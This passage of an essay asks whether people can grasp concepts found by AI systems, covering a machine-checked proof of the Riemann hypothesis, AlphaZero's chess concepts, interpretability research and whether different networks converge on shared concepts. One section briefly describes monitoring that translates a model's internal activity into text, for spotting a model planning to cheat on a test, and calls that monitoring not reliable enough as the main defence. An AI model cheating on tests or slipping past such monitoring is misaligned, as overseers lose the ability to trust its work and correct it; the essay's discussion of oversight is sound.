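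Alpöge published the proof as code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The code has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Someone reading one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would need about eight years to finish.

Alpöge doesn't fully understand the proof himself. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* describes the four-page note he posted with the proof. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He warned in a footnote that he was not yet an expert on those parts and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

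OpenAI had announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement than the full Riemann hypothesis, on 6 October. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that this proof used many things people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. At first glance, he thought the proof of the full hypothesis was "completely different".

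If that impression holds up, the Riemann proof may contain concepts no mathematician had. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, which quotes him, predicted that mathematicians would spend the next few months on the proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes efforts to turn the code into shorter explanations that specialists could follow.

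The fact that nobody has managed this in two weeks means little. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians took until 2006 to publish complete accounts of it, even though a human had written it, only a few dozen pages at a time. The length of the Riemann proof is not decisive either, because Lean code spells out steps that a mathematician would skip. The ideas might or might not fit into a few hundred pages.

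People may also be able to understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true without understanding Claude's proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written, without AI, a 900-page draft of a different proof, which mathematicians are still working through. If it is correct, it may explain the result well, but people still would not know what Claude had seen.

### Reading the network

Researchers can also look for a machine's concepts directly, as Schut and colleagues did. Anthropic has a large team working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team's Jack Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team would now concentrate on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text had proved much easier. Anthropic already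 bases some of its monitoring on this method, though the team doesn't consider it reliable enough to be the main defence.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to know whether a model is planning to cheat on a test, since we have words for that. It is less helpful for finding ideas we lack. Turkish, for example, has a verb ending that shows the speaker didn't witness an event but heard about it or inferred it. If a translator renders such a sentence as "he left", the English reads well and the reader can't tell that anything is missing. The translator could add "apparently", because English speakers have the idea even though they lack the ending. If a model used a distinction that people had no idea of, the text might leave it out and still read smoothly.

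One could test whether a text description of a system's activity leaves something out by asking a second system to rebuild the activity from the text alone. If the second system failed badly, the description must have been incomplete. But the missing information might be a deep idea or a minor detail, such as the exact shade of blue in a photograph.

In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz discusses a claim from October 2026 about neurons, the small units of a network whose activity researchers measure. The claim is that most neurons have a single meaning that people can interpret, and that researchers could feasibly label them one by one. He called this excellent news but thought the first reactions were exaggerated. Labels would help, but they would not be enough to explain how thousands of neurons work together.

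### Whether different minds form the same concepts

Humans would have a better chance of understanding a superintelligence if any mind that studied the same world formed roughly the same concepts. AlphaZero provides some evidence that this can happen. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) tested whether a simple formula could predict human chess concepts from the network's internal activity. For many concepts it could, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game and was never rewarded for thinking like a person. The concepts became predictable in this way at around the same time as AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly.

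Being able to read a concept from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. The information may be there incidentally, just as the length of a person's shadow carries information about their height. Still, it would be surprising if AlphaZero had so much information about what matters to chess players and didn't use it.

Schut and colleagues also estimated how much AlphaZero's games contain that human games do not. They fed about 17,000 positions from each into the network and counted how many independent directions its internal activity covered. In one of the later layers, grandmasters' games covered 7,857 directions and AlphaZero's games 8,269, about 5 per cent more. Even a small difference could be important, because a direction is only a rough stand-in for a concept and one new concept can matter more than many others.

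Other researchers have compared networks with each other. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that networks become more alike as they improve, even when some learn from text and others from images. They tested whether different networks treat the same things as similar. Better language models matched image models more closely, but the best score was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Jha and colleagues went further with text alone in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), translating the lists of numbers that one model uses to represent texts into those of another, without any examples of the same text in both.

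Nearly all of these networks learned from things that people had written, photographed or labelled, so they may resemble each other because they all resemble us. AlphaZero is a more interesting case because it didn't learn from human examples. But people invented chess, and anyone who wants to win has to consider material and king safety. A mind with its own aims might need to notice different things.

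### More capable at what?

The systems that proved these theorems are not ahead of people at everything. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and other researchers at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right every time over repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question. Almost three-quarters of the wrong answers came from failing to see what was in a picture, and extra time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

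*Understanding AI* similarly argues that the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond fields such as mathematics and programming, so a model that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding.

This fits Pachocki's view that no single scale can compare AI with human intelligence. A mathematician may be unable to follow Claude's proof but easily understand a photograph that Claude misreads. That ability won't help her understand the proof. To understand a system in the areas where it is ahead of us, we need the abilities that matter in those areas. The gaps where it is behind us may also close, since an average of 86 per cent is already high.

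### How an idea beyond us might go unnoticed

Every case in which people learned from AI began with something they already understood. Mathematicians had stated the Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis and knew what it would mean to settle them. Chess players know what counts as winning. A model that found a deep result it could express only in unfamiliar terms might never report it, because nobody had asked. If it did, a mathematician might dismiss the result as nonsense.

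The same selection affects which successes we hear about. Tao wrote about a counterexample he could mostly explain. Few people would publish a post about one they had studied for a week without learning anything.

Mathematics offers one way to detect an idea that people can't grasp. A proof in Lean has to define every notion it uses, and each definition has to rest on earlier ones, down to axioms that people know. So if there is a strange idea in the 17 million lines of Claude's Riemann proof, it will have a definition that a specialist can read, and other parts of the proof will refer to it repeatedly. If several good mathematicians studied such a definition for years and could follow every symbol, but still couldn't say what it was for or use it on a new problem, that would be the best evidence yet of a concept that people can't grasp.

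None of this work bears much on values. People had told AlphaZero to win and Claude to find a proof, so nobody had to work out what either was trying to do. A superintelligence's aims might be harder to learn than its mathematics, because people would have no agreed question to start from and no program to check the answer.
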